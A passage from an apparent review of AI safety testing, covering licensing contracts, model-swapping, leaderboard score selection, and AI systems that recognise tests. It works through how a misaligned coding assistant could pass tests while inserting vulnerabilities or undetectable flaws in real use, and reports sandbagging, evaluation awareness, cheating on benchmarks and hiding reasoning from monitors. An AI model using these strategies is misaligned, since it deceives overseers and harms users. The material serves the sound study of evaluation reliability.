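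Making the test stricter hardly helps. Even if unsafe systems never passed, a developer would enter if it thought its system had more than about a 0.13 per cent chance of being safe. A higher fee works better. A $400 million fee could deter every developer that thinks its system is more likely unsafe than safe, provided that unsafe systems almost never pass. A developer that is sure its system is safe would still expect to gain $400 million. But many smaller companies could not pay such a fee, and Singh and colleagues warn that shifting the burden of proof onto providers may strengthen large, established firms.

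When hopeful developers enter, the tester must rely on the test to catch unsafe systems. If half of the entrants have unsafe systems, only about one approved system in 800 is unsafe. If 99 per cent do, about 11 per cent of approved systems are unsafe. Overconfident developers are therefore less of a problem here than under the late-incident contract, which paid anyone who signed. A developer that wrongly believes its system is safe will usually lose its fee and get no licence.

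The other assumption is that developers maximise expected profit. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), one of several later works that relax this assumption, lets the decision to submit a proposal depend on the agent's utility as well as its private information. Bates and colleagues show that risk aversion doesn't weaken the deterrent, because someone who dislikes risk will also refuse a gamble with no expected profit. However, risk aversion may also lead some developers of safe systems to refuse a licence.

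A taste for risk is more dangerous. A company close to bankruptcy might pay the fee for a 0.1 per cent chance of $1 billion, because the money would otherwise go to its creditors. Entering the test could also attract attention or investors worth more to a developer than the fee.

### Results that arrive over time

Regulators often learn about a product gradually and may want to approve it in stages. This could let the developer of an unsafe system wait for a lucky streak of test results and then stop testing. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, design licences that deter such developers whatever stopping rule they use.

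The tester keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and rises when the results point to safety. If the system is unsafe, the measure's average must be at most 1, no matter when the developer stops. Statisticians call such a measure an e-process. Chugg and colleagues prove that when the developer receives its reward only at the end, the licence deters every unsafe developer if and only if the reward divided by the fee is an e-process.

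The tester can tie rewards given along the way to milestones in the evidence. An unsafe system has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever raising the evidence to 100, and at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever raising it to 1,000. If the fee is $1 million, the tester could offer a limited release worth $50 million when the evidence reaches 100 and a wider one worth a further $500 million when it reaches 1,000. The developer of an unsafe system would expect at most $500,000 from each release, for a total no greater than the fee.

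Developers of good products can benefit from such a contract without knowing exactly how good their products are, but knowing helps. In one simulation, the product passed each test 70 per cent of the time, and the tester required a pass rate above 50 per cent. A patient developer earned at least 98 per cent of the best possible reward with each of three fixed strategies that rely on knowledge of the product. A strategy that learned from the results as they came in earned less.

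All these licences are designed for a product whose quality is already fixed. But an AI company can also change the quality after signing, for example by secretly answering some requests with a cheaper model. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and solving it requires a contract that influences what the company does after signing, as well as whether it signs. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies this problem for customers who can leave at any time, and shows that two common ways of paying for results can backfire.

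One way is to pay the provider for each success. If the customer leaves after the first success, the provider receives one payment whichever model it uses. Velasevic and colleagues compare two older models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61 per cent of tasks at a cost of 27.03 per step, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 50 per cent at 8.05 per step. Reaching the first success therefore costs the provider about 44 on average with Opus and 16 with Sonnet, so the provider prefers Sonnet.

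The other way is to pay only if every task succeeds. If the contract has a fixed length, this gives the provider a reason to use the better model, and does so at the lowest expected cost to the customer. But if the contract instead lasts until the customer leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid, and again saves money by using the cheaper model.

Velasevic and colleagues find that, of the contracts that avoid these problems, the one with the smallest maximum payment has the form of a statistical test. The test compares how likely the results are under each of the two models and remains valid whenever the customer leaves. The customer has to set aside more money if the better model costs much more than the cheaper one or if their results are hard to tell apart. A safety tester would face the same difficulty if the cheaper model failed only slightly more often.

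Better evidence can make the models easier to tell apart, but collecting it costs money. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), the customer starts with a cheap check and then decides whether to pay for a detailed inspection. A safety tester could similarly run automated prompts first and hire specialists only after certain results.

In one of their examples, inspection uses up everything the customer would gain. A good model costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the customer. The cheap check reveals nothing, and finding out which model the provider used takes an inspection that costs 1. To get the good model, the customer has to pay 1 for the inspection and 1 to the provider, and so gains nothing.

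Inspecting at random can be cheaper than inspecting by a fixed rule. In theory, the customer can bring the expected cost of inspection close to zero by inspecting very rarely and promising the provider an enormous payment if an inspection goes well. Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic and study two restrictions that each rule it out. In the first, the customer can't commit in advance to how often it will inspect. In the second, a payment after an inspection can't exceed the payment without one. Under either restriction, random inspection never leaves the customer worse off than a fixed rule, and sometimes leaves it better off.

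## The case that testing fails when the tested system reasons about the test

A company can deceive its customer by secretly switching to a cheaper model after signing a contract. But test results can also mislead when the company is honest and changes nothing, because the system may behave differently during tests. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that testers of advanced AI should design their tests with this possibility in mind.

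Economic models of expert testing don't account for a tested system that reasons about the test. In these models, the expert chooses his claim strategically, but the source of the data doesn't react to the test. The minmax proofs treat nature as an opponent, but only to find the worst case. A drug works the same way whether or not a regulator is watching. But an AI system can take in information about its situation, so its answers may depend on how the tester tests and what she will do with the results. If they do, the system becomes a third strategic party, alongside the developer and the tester.

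In the earlier contracts, the developer pays the fees and penalties, so they give the system no reason to behave well. In the models that follow, the tester can influence the system only by deciding whether to release it. *Friend or Foe* (2025), a paper on delegating decisions to an AI that may be hostile, notes that economic theory has only recently begun to study such problems.

### Deception that nobody intended

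Kovařík and colleagues' argument requires only that an AI system behave *as if* it were reasoning about the test, not that it have consciousness or desires. Some Volkswagen diesel cars did this when their software detected an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode. People planned that deception, as they did with HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and rejected them months later.

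Other cases involved no such plan. Researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object by rewarding it when human judges approved. The hand learned to look as if it were grasping the object. In another experiment, researchers bred digital organisms and tried to prevent fast replication by measuring the rate in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in the others.

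Training can have the same effect on an AI system, because it favours whatever behaviour scores well. A developer may therefore report its test results truthfully and believe its safety claim, but still be wrong.

### What a clean record seems to prove

Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of an AI coding assistant. In each task, the assistant can write secure code or insert a security vulnerability. A company runs it on 1,000 test tasks and releases it for 10,000 real ones only if the tests reveal no vulnerability. The company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it pursues objectives its developer doesn't want. A misaligned assistant gains from inserting vulnerabilities in real use but not in tests.

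The naive calculation assumes that a misaligned assistant inserts a vulnerability in 1 per cent of tasks, whatever the circumstances. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is then 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004 per cent. An aligned assistant always passes, so a clean record cuts the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

Like the economic models, this calculation assumes that the data do not change in response to the test. It also treats the 1 per cent as known, which matters because an assistant that inserted a vulnerability once in 100,000 tasks would pass 99 per cent of the time.

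### When the system recognises every test

Now suppose the assistant can always tell a test from a real task, perhaps because the company uses a well-known set of test questions. A misaligned assistant can write secure code in all 1,000 tests and insert a vulnerability in all 10,000 real tasks. Aligned and misaligned assistants are then both certain to pass, so a clean record leaves the odds of misalignment at 50:50, and running more tests would not change them.

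A system that reasons about the test breaks the assumption that the same process produces its test results and its later behaviour. The licences in the previous section also depend on this assumption, because they can't deter a developer whose unsafe system always passes. The late-incident contract could still catch the assistant, but the tester would have to keep collecting data after release, when the vulnerabilities are already doing harm.

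*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes a similar argument about red teaming, in which testers look for prompts that make a system fail. Red teams treat testing as a search for existing errors. If the system can tell it is being tested, harder tests may only teach it to misbehave outside them. No finite amount of observed behaviour can then distinguish a safe system from one that complies only when observed.

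Tests can still show what a system can do. An assistant that writes secure code in a test is capable of it, whatever it does later. But a system that fails a test of dangerous skills may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) develop a theory of contracts with AI agents that assumes an agent can hide its capabilities but can't fake them.

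The asymmetry makes it hard to use tests to prove that a system can't recognise tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this objection to Google DeepMind's argument, which relied on its model's poor results in tests of situational awareness, the ability to understand one's own circumstances. A model with even modest awareness would have the means and the incentive to do badly on such tests, so the argument is circular.

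### When the system recognises no tests

The company might instead make its tests so realistic that the assistant can't tell them from real tasks. The assistant must also have no memory of earlier tasks, since it could otherwise count them and work out when the tests had ended. A misaligned assistant then has to choose one probability of inserting a vulnerability, *p*, and use it everywhere. Kovařík and colleagues assume that it picks the best rate for its own ends:

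1. It passes all 1,000 tests with probability (1 − *p*)^1,000.
2. If the company releases it, it inserts 10,000 × *p* vulnerabilities on average.
3. In the simplest version, each vulnerability in real use is worth 1 to it, while secure code and not being released are both worth 0. Its expected payoff is therefore (1 − *p*)^1,000 × 10,000*p*.
4. A higher *p* means more vulnerabilities after release but a lower chance of release. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − *p* = 1,000*p*, so the best rate is 1/1,001, or about 1 in 1,000.

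At this rate the assistant passes about 37 per cent of the time and then inserts about 10 vulnerabilities. The tests catch most misaligned assistants and restrain the rest. But a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50 to about 27 per cent, which makes it much weaker evidence than it was in the naive calculation.

With 10,000 tests, the best rate falls to about 1 in 10,000. The assistant still passes about 37 per cent of the time because it has become more careful, but it now inserts only about one vulnerability after release.

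These results depend on the assistant's being indifferent between writing secure code in real use and not being released. The general formula in the same paper gives very different results if it is not, even with the original 1,000 tests:

| Payoff for secure code in a real task | Best rate of vulnerabilities | Chance of passing | Average vulnerabilities after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | about 50% | almost 0 | about 5,000 |
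| −0.01 | about 1.1% | about 1 in 57,000 | about 109 |
| 0 | about 0.1% | about 37% | about 10 |
| +0.01 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

An assistant that hates writing secure code takes so many risks that the tests almost always catch it. One that gains even slightly from secure code never misbehaves, because it has too much to lose. An assistant that is indifferent to secure code is the worst of these cases for the company. Whatever the assistant wants, if it misbehaves at the same rate in every task, the expected number of vulnerabilities can't exceed about 3.7, counting zero when the company doesn't release it.

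The assistant sets its rate according to the number of tests and the pass mark, which breaks the premise that the rate exists independently of the test. But the rate is still the same in tests and real tasks, so the tester can check a claim about it in the usual way.

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024), which the example draws on, considers how a tester could keep the system unsure whether it is being tested. She could run many copies of it from the same starting state, or reset it after each task. If she can't erase its memory, she could draw the number of tests at random and keep it secret. For example, she might draw a number from 0 to 99 and release the system after that many clean tests. A misaligned system that would rather not be released than behave well does best to misbehave in its first task, so she catches it 99 times in 100.

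Her rule requires her to release the system without any test if she draws zero, and she will want to break it if she thinks misalignment is likely. Chen and colleagues prove that unless she can bind herself to the rule, tests are worthless against a system that remembers them. Such a system can behave well until a point where it would be sure to misbehave if released, so a clean record up to then gives her no more reason to trust it than she had at the start. If the system forgets earlier tests, testing can work even without a binding rule.

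### When there are occasional telltale signs

Most real tests probably lie between these extremes. In another version of the example, the assistant usually can't tell whether a task is real or a test, but sometimes it finds an unmistakable sign. It still remembers nothing between tasks. A misaligned assistant will always insert a vulnerability when it knows the task is real, and always write secure code when it knows the task is a test. When it finds no sign, its best choice depends on whether signs are common in real tasks or in tests.

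Suppose 1 per cent of real tasks carry a sign that they are real, and no tests do. The assistant can then expect about 100 safe opportunities to insert vulnerabilities after release, which it would lose by failing a test. If it also inserted vulnerabilities in one in a million of the unmarked tasks, it would gain about 0.01 vulnerabilities on average but lose about 0.1 through the added risk of failing. It therefore behaves perfectly until it sees a sign, a strategy Kovařík and colleagues compare to waiting for a green flag. Because no test carries a sign, the assistant passes every test, however many are run.

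Now suppose that real tasks carry no signs, but all except one in 2,000 tests do. A task without a sign is then probably real, and the assistant will never get a better opportunity. With 1,000 tests, it does best to insert a vulnerability in every unmarked task. The tests catch it if even one of them lacks a sign, so more tests help. The best-reply formula of Chen and colleagues gives these results for an assistant that is indifferent to writing secure code:

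| Where signs appear | Number of tests | Chance of passing | Average vulnerabilities after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of real tasks | 1,000 | 100% | 100 |
| 1% of real tasks | 10,000 | 100% | 100 |
| All but 1 in 2,000 tests | 1,000 | about 61% | 10,000 |
| All but 1 in 2,000 tests | 10,000 | about 37% | about 2,000 |

The assumption that test and use come from the same process fails again, though only partly. Collecting ten times as much data would normally give a more reliable answer, but here that depends on which tasks the system can recognize as tests.

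Chen and colleagues find a condition under which enough tests will expose almost every misaligned system. Any sign the system might see in real use must also appear in the tests with at least some minimum probability, so that no sign proves a task is real. A tester can work towards this by copying details of real use into her tests. The result also assumes that the system would rather not be released than behave well. If the assistant is indifferent between the two, it may insert vulnerabilities at a tiny rate and keep a good chance of passing, as before.

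### When the tester can't recognise the harm

In the example so far, the company spots every vulnerability. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that can "pretend", that is, do whatever harm it can without any risk of detection, for example by writing code with a flaw too subtle for the reviewers to find. A misaligned assistant would then never write secure code, because pretending looks the same to the company and is worth more to the assistant.

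By the earlier formula, if an undetectable flaw gives the assistant at least 1/1,001 of the payoff from an obvious vulnerability, the assistant does best never to risk an obvious one. It passes all 1,000 tests and puts a hidden flaw into all 10,000 real tasks, even though it can't tell tests from real tasks.

The economic models assume that the tester sees the outcome correctly, as she does when she draws a coloured ball. That assumption fails here, and neither more tests nor larger penalties can fix the problem, because the test can only be as good as the tester's ability to recognise harm. Her task is even harder because aligned assistants will also sometimes write insecure code by mistake. She therefore can't treat a single vulnerability as proof of misalignment, and a misaligned assistant can pass off some of its sabotage as error.

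### How realistic tests would have to be

Kovařík and colleagues call their models basic illustrations and warn against trusting results that hold only inside a model. The models leave out the cost of testing and much else. The case without recognition suggests that a large enough test could reduce the harm as far as anyone liked, but this would be false if there were telltale signs or hidden flaws. Richer models are also hard to solve. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, report that a leading commercial solver could find the best strategy only in very small forgetful-agent problems, though other methods quickly find strategies that no small change would improve.

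Kovařík and colleagues think that people who expect companies to always be able to make tests indistinguishable from reality are speculating about future methods and systems. They think researchers should settle the question by developing the methods and trying them out. More capable AI will help testers build realistic tests, but it will also be better at spotting tests, and nobody knows which effect will be stronger. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) takes seriously the objection that a capable agent could run a randomly chosen experiment to find out whether it is in a simulation, but argues that, at least under certain conditions, tests could be indistinguishable from reality in practice.

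The standard is strict, however. An indifferent assistant can pass all of 1,000 tests if it can recognise just one in 1,000 real tasks as real. Santos-Grueiro tries to meet the standard by training models to ignore the clues that distinguish tests from use. This reduced the unwanted behaviour in several artificial examples without making the models less useful. But in some examples the clues could still be detected inside the model, and he doesn't claim that the method can guarantee safety.

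Others hope that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, will reveal deception directly. Kovařík and colleagues reply that a system might learn to mislead these methods too, though this may be harder than passing an ordinary test. They also argue against waiting for more evidence before worrying, because successful deception might go unnoticed and remedies take time to develop. Santos-Grueiro cites experiments in which language models distinguished tests from real use better than chance.

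Some pessimists think that testing will fail completely against systems far more capable than people, and that work on better tests creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues accept that a more capable system might pick up enough clues to recognise every test, but they think the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

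## Do test results come from the system that will be deployed?

The contracts and licences described so far work only if a system behaves in the test as it will in use. An AI system may recognise the test and behave differently, as in the example of the coding assistant, or the developer may publish results that don't represent the product it sells. A fee or penalty can discourage a developer from picking flattering results, but it has less effect on a change in behaviour that the developer hasn't noticed.

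### How often models recognise a test

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often this text mentions that the situation looks like a test.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study in which OpenAI's model o3 sometimes remarked that a task looked like a test of alignment. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined a stretch of o3's training that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. During that stretch, the share of alignment tests in which o3 made such remarks rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, while the share on tests of ability stayed at zero.

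This looks like a side effect of training, since that stretch of training contained no alignment tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain it, because in one test the model's reasoning about graders and monitors became more common while its reasoning overall stayed about the same length. The model's reasoning about the test increased during training when the researchers told it that a high score would block its release, but not when they told it that a low score would.

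Newer models show more signs of evaluation awareness. The figures below for OpenAI's models come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model. Those for Anthropic's Claude models come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

| Model | Setting | Share with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's simulated coding work | 2.8% |
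| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's simulated coding work | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's deception tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's deception tests | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's behaviour audits | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's behaviour audits | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's behaviour audits | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's behaviour audits | 43% |

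Figures are comparable only if they come from the same setting. Anthropic, for instance, counts cases where signs inside the model link its awareness of a test to a choice it makes, whether or not the model mentions that awareness.

For the simulated coding work, OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks from its staff and had each model continue them from the same point, while another model imitated the tools. Only 0.76 per cent of the original sessions showed evaluation awareness. Tests built from real work can therefore still look like tests, although the comparison is rough because several models produced the original sessions. OpenAI puts more weight on a check in which GPT-5.6 Sol compared Astra's simulated sessions with the real ones. Sol mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time; random guessing would give 50 per cent.

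Evaluation awareness is also increasing in other models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic found significantly more spoken awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research lab Neo Research found evaluation awareness in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the American level within months.

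A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that when Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview, it found that the model recognised a test without saying so in 6.5 per cent of cases and said so in only 0.8 per cent. A fall in how often a model mentions being tested is therefore hard to interpret. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify records, the model reasoned about graders and oversight in 54.9 per cent of cases at the end of capabilities training and 2.7 per cent at release, while its misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned not to mention the grader.

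### Whether recognition changes behaviour

If a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, recognising the test doesn't distort the results. To find out whether this was true of o3, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited its chain of thought. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. It shows that o3 behaved better when it thought about being tested, but still often misbehaved.

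A small experiment suggests that some models change their behaviour more than others when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

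Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI published in November 2026. They compared how six models responded to warnings, such as a message denying access, in a test and in similar situations in real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models remarked on being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use.

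The explanation may be what the models thought the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When they guessed that they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, and therefore disregard the warning, they succeeded 22.8 per cent of the time. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

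If a system behaves better in tests than in use, a safety tester will pass unsafe products. If it behaves worse in tests, she will reject true claims and punish honest developers.

She also can't take an individual result at face value. In one of Apollo Research's simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model was so often aware of being tested and testing time was short. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had similar doubts about bad behaviour it observed. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs. It also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute is unsure whether Astra would do the same in a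 real one.

### A score that depends on how the tester counts cheating

A system can also get a good score without doing the task. The testing organisation METR (2026) ran into this problem in June 2026 when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or does something the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depends heavily on what METR does with those attempts:

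| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Suppose the developer had claimed that the system can't complete 100-hour tasks. METR's usual method would support this claim, but counting cheating as success would refute it. A tester therefore has to decide how to score cheating before she sees the data. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it relied partly on other evidence to judge the model's abilities.

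The model may also cheat on customers' tasks, so its cheating in tests doesn't prove that it behaves differently when tested. But if those tasks offer fewer chances to cheat, a test score that includes cheating overstates what the model can do for customers.

Cheating rates vary enough between models to suggest that developers can influence them. The testing company Gray Swan measured how often models exploited flaws in the scoring of 25 scenarios. The rate ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. A low rate isn't necessarily reassuring, though. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

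Cheating doesn't always distort a score this much. Anthropic found three more problems in the web-research test BrowseComp that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in an unintended way. Marking them wrong lowered its score only from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent.

### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can mislead a tester even if its models don't react to tests. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. They analysed data on about 2 million comparisons and 243 models, and found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

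Picking the highest score produces an upward bias, because some versions score higher by chance. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The gap between the identical copies is within the margin of error, but a company that can choose which score to publish can always choose the higher one. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will on average score about 20 points too high.

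The same practice would undermine a safety test. If a test wrongly passes 5 per cent of unsafe systems and its errors are independent, a developer that submits 27 unsafe versions has about a 75 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The licences described earlier guard against this by requiring the full fee for every attempt. Singh, Nan and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

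Many of these researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome. They acknowledge that companies have legitimate reasons to test versions privately. But publishing only the best result is deliberate, whereas o3 learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

### Test material, faulty tests and test software

Developers can also train their models on material that resembles the test. Singh, Nan and colleagues trained models with different shares of Chatbot Arena data but kept the total amount of training the same. Raising the share from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena leaderboard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The models improved little on other tasks.

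This experiment doesn't show that any company trained on the data to climb the leaderboard. Developers can also train a model on test questions by accident, since they use large amounts of text from the internet and many tests are public. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that its audit of the coding test SWE-bench Verified had found that leading models were trained on some of the problems. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Earlier exposure can inflate a model's score and faulty checks can lower it, so a tester can't correct the score without knowing the size of each effect.

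Test results also depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can find its way in unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, obtained this result with software that includes OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software, which is the same for every company's models.

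The standard score is better for comparing models, while the higher one may be more relevant to customers who use Astra with the same features. A safety claim about "the model" could refer to either setup, so it should specify the version and the software along with the failure rate.

### What hidden tests and version checks can achieve

A developer can't train on test questions that are kept secret until after training. Similarly, OpenAI created the warnings test after it had finished training Astra. Astra tried to get round the restriction in 19 per cent of cases at the highest reasoning setting, compared with 64 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Training on the test can't explain Astra's lower rate. But a model can suspect that a question is artificial without having seen it before. In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, which used a test of the same name, the models often recognised that they were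 being tested.

Secrecy also makes it harder for others to check the tester. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on organisations that hide some or all of their evaluation process. The system being tested may also try to uncover hidden tests, as METR found GPT-5.6 Sol had done on one task.

More realistic tests may help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats a test in which the model reasons about its grading much like a test whose questions the model saw in training. OpenAI found almost no such reasoning when it simulated use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but much more in some artificial tests. In its later simulations with Astra, such reasoning was about as common as in real use. This suggests that simulations avoid part of the problem, although mentions of being tested were more common in Astra's simulated sessions than in the original models' real ones.

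The tester also has to make sure that customers get the version she tested, which doesn't always happen. Singh, Nan and colleagues note that the version of a model on Chatbot Arena may differ from the one the public can use. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra, whereas METR had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR received an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. Testing a more able version gives a more cautious estimate of dangerous abilities, but it provides little evidence about whether the released version behaves well.

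A tester with access to the model's files could check whether their digital fingerprint matches that of the files in use. Without access, she can send the same prompts to the public service and compare the answers. If the tested version fails on 1 per cent of prompts and the public version on 2 per cent, she needs to send each version about 2,300 prompts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, she needs about 23,000 each. Comparing the wording of the answers may reveal a substitution sooner. None of these comparisons would reveal that the right model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

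### What deeper access adds

Apollo Research argues that outside testers can no longer rely on a model's answers alone. It wants them to be able to read the full chain of thought, test versions with fewer safeguards, retrain the model and inspect its internal activity while it works. If a developer can suppress its model's awareness of being tested, outside testers should be able to do so too.

The o3 experiment shows why such access would be useful, since Apollo needed it to edit the model's reasoning. Anthropic went further and suppressed Claude Mythos Preview's internal signals related to tests and monitoring. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's safety report, this made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with these signals suppressed, it misbehaved less than two earlier, unmodified Claude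 models. Awareness of being tested had therefore made Mythos Preview look somewhat safer than it was, but didn't account for all of its good behaviour.

Apollo has an interest in arguing for deeper access, which would make its own work easier and more valuable. Its argument also depends on methods that may become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that when OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly in tests on purpose, the model could do so without monitors detecting it. Astra's chain of thought also contained less incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that if developers train models not to reason about graders, the models may only get better at hiding that reasoning. Internal signals could have the same weakness if developers train against them, although Apollo considers them harder to suppress than what a model writes.

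### What measurement would settle the point

The most direct evidence would come from comparing the same version of a system on matched tasks in tests and in real use. Hsu and Arnesen's study comes closest, but it covers one behaviour in one company's models, and that company published it. An outside tester could draw real sessions at random after release and mix them with test sessions, so that the graders don't know which are which. The tester would have to set the scoring rules in advance and confirm that both sets come from the same version.

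Serious failures are rare, so comparing their rates in testing and real use would require large samples. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour in 0.063 per cent of tasks. If the rate in real use were twice as high, a tester would need about 37,000 tasks from each setting to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. She would also have to repeat the comparison for new versions, since the gap in Hsu and Arnesen's study differed so much between models.

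The comparison alone wouldn't show whether recognizing a test causes the gap, because real tasks may differ from tests in other ways. To find out, the tester would also need to change whether the system classifies its task as a test, as Apollo and OpenAI did with o3, and see whether the gap shrinks.

If the gap turned out to be stable, she could allow for it. Suppose systems of a certain type never fail more than three times as often in use as in tests. She could then check a claim that such a system fails less than 1 per cent of the time in use by requiring a failure rate below a third of 1 per cent in the test. This would work only for failures that the graders can recognise.

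## Do developers know the risks of their own systems?

In the economic models, an expert knows the true probabilities. It isn't obvious that any AI developer does. How often a model gives harmful answers is a result of training, not an engineer's decision, and the company estimates this rate largely as an outside tester would, by running the model and counting. The company has more data and better access, but its estimate may still be wrong.

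### How well a developer can forecast

The best public evidence comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took real conversations with an earlier model, without the users' identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
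2. They had the new model write the next reply.
3. They ran an automated audit of these replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. For each known kind, another model counted the cases using fixed instructions. The resulting rate was the forecast.
5. After the release, they repeated the count on real conversations with the new model.

The main trial covered GPT-5.4 and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These are some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

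| Misbehaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
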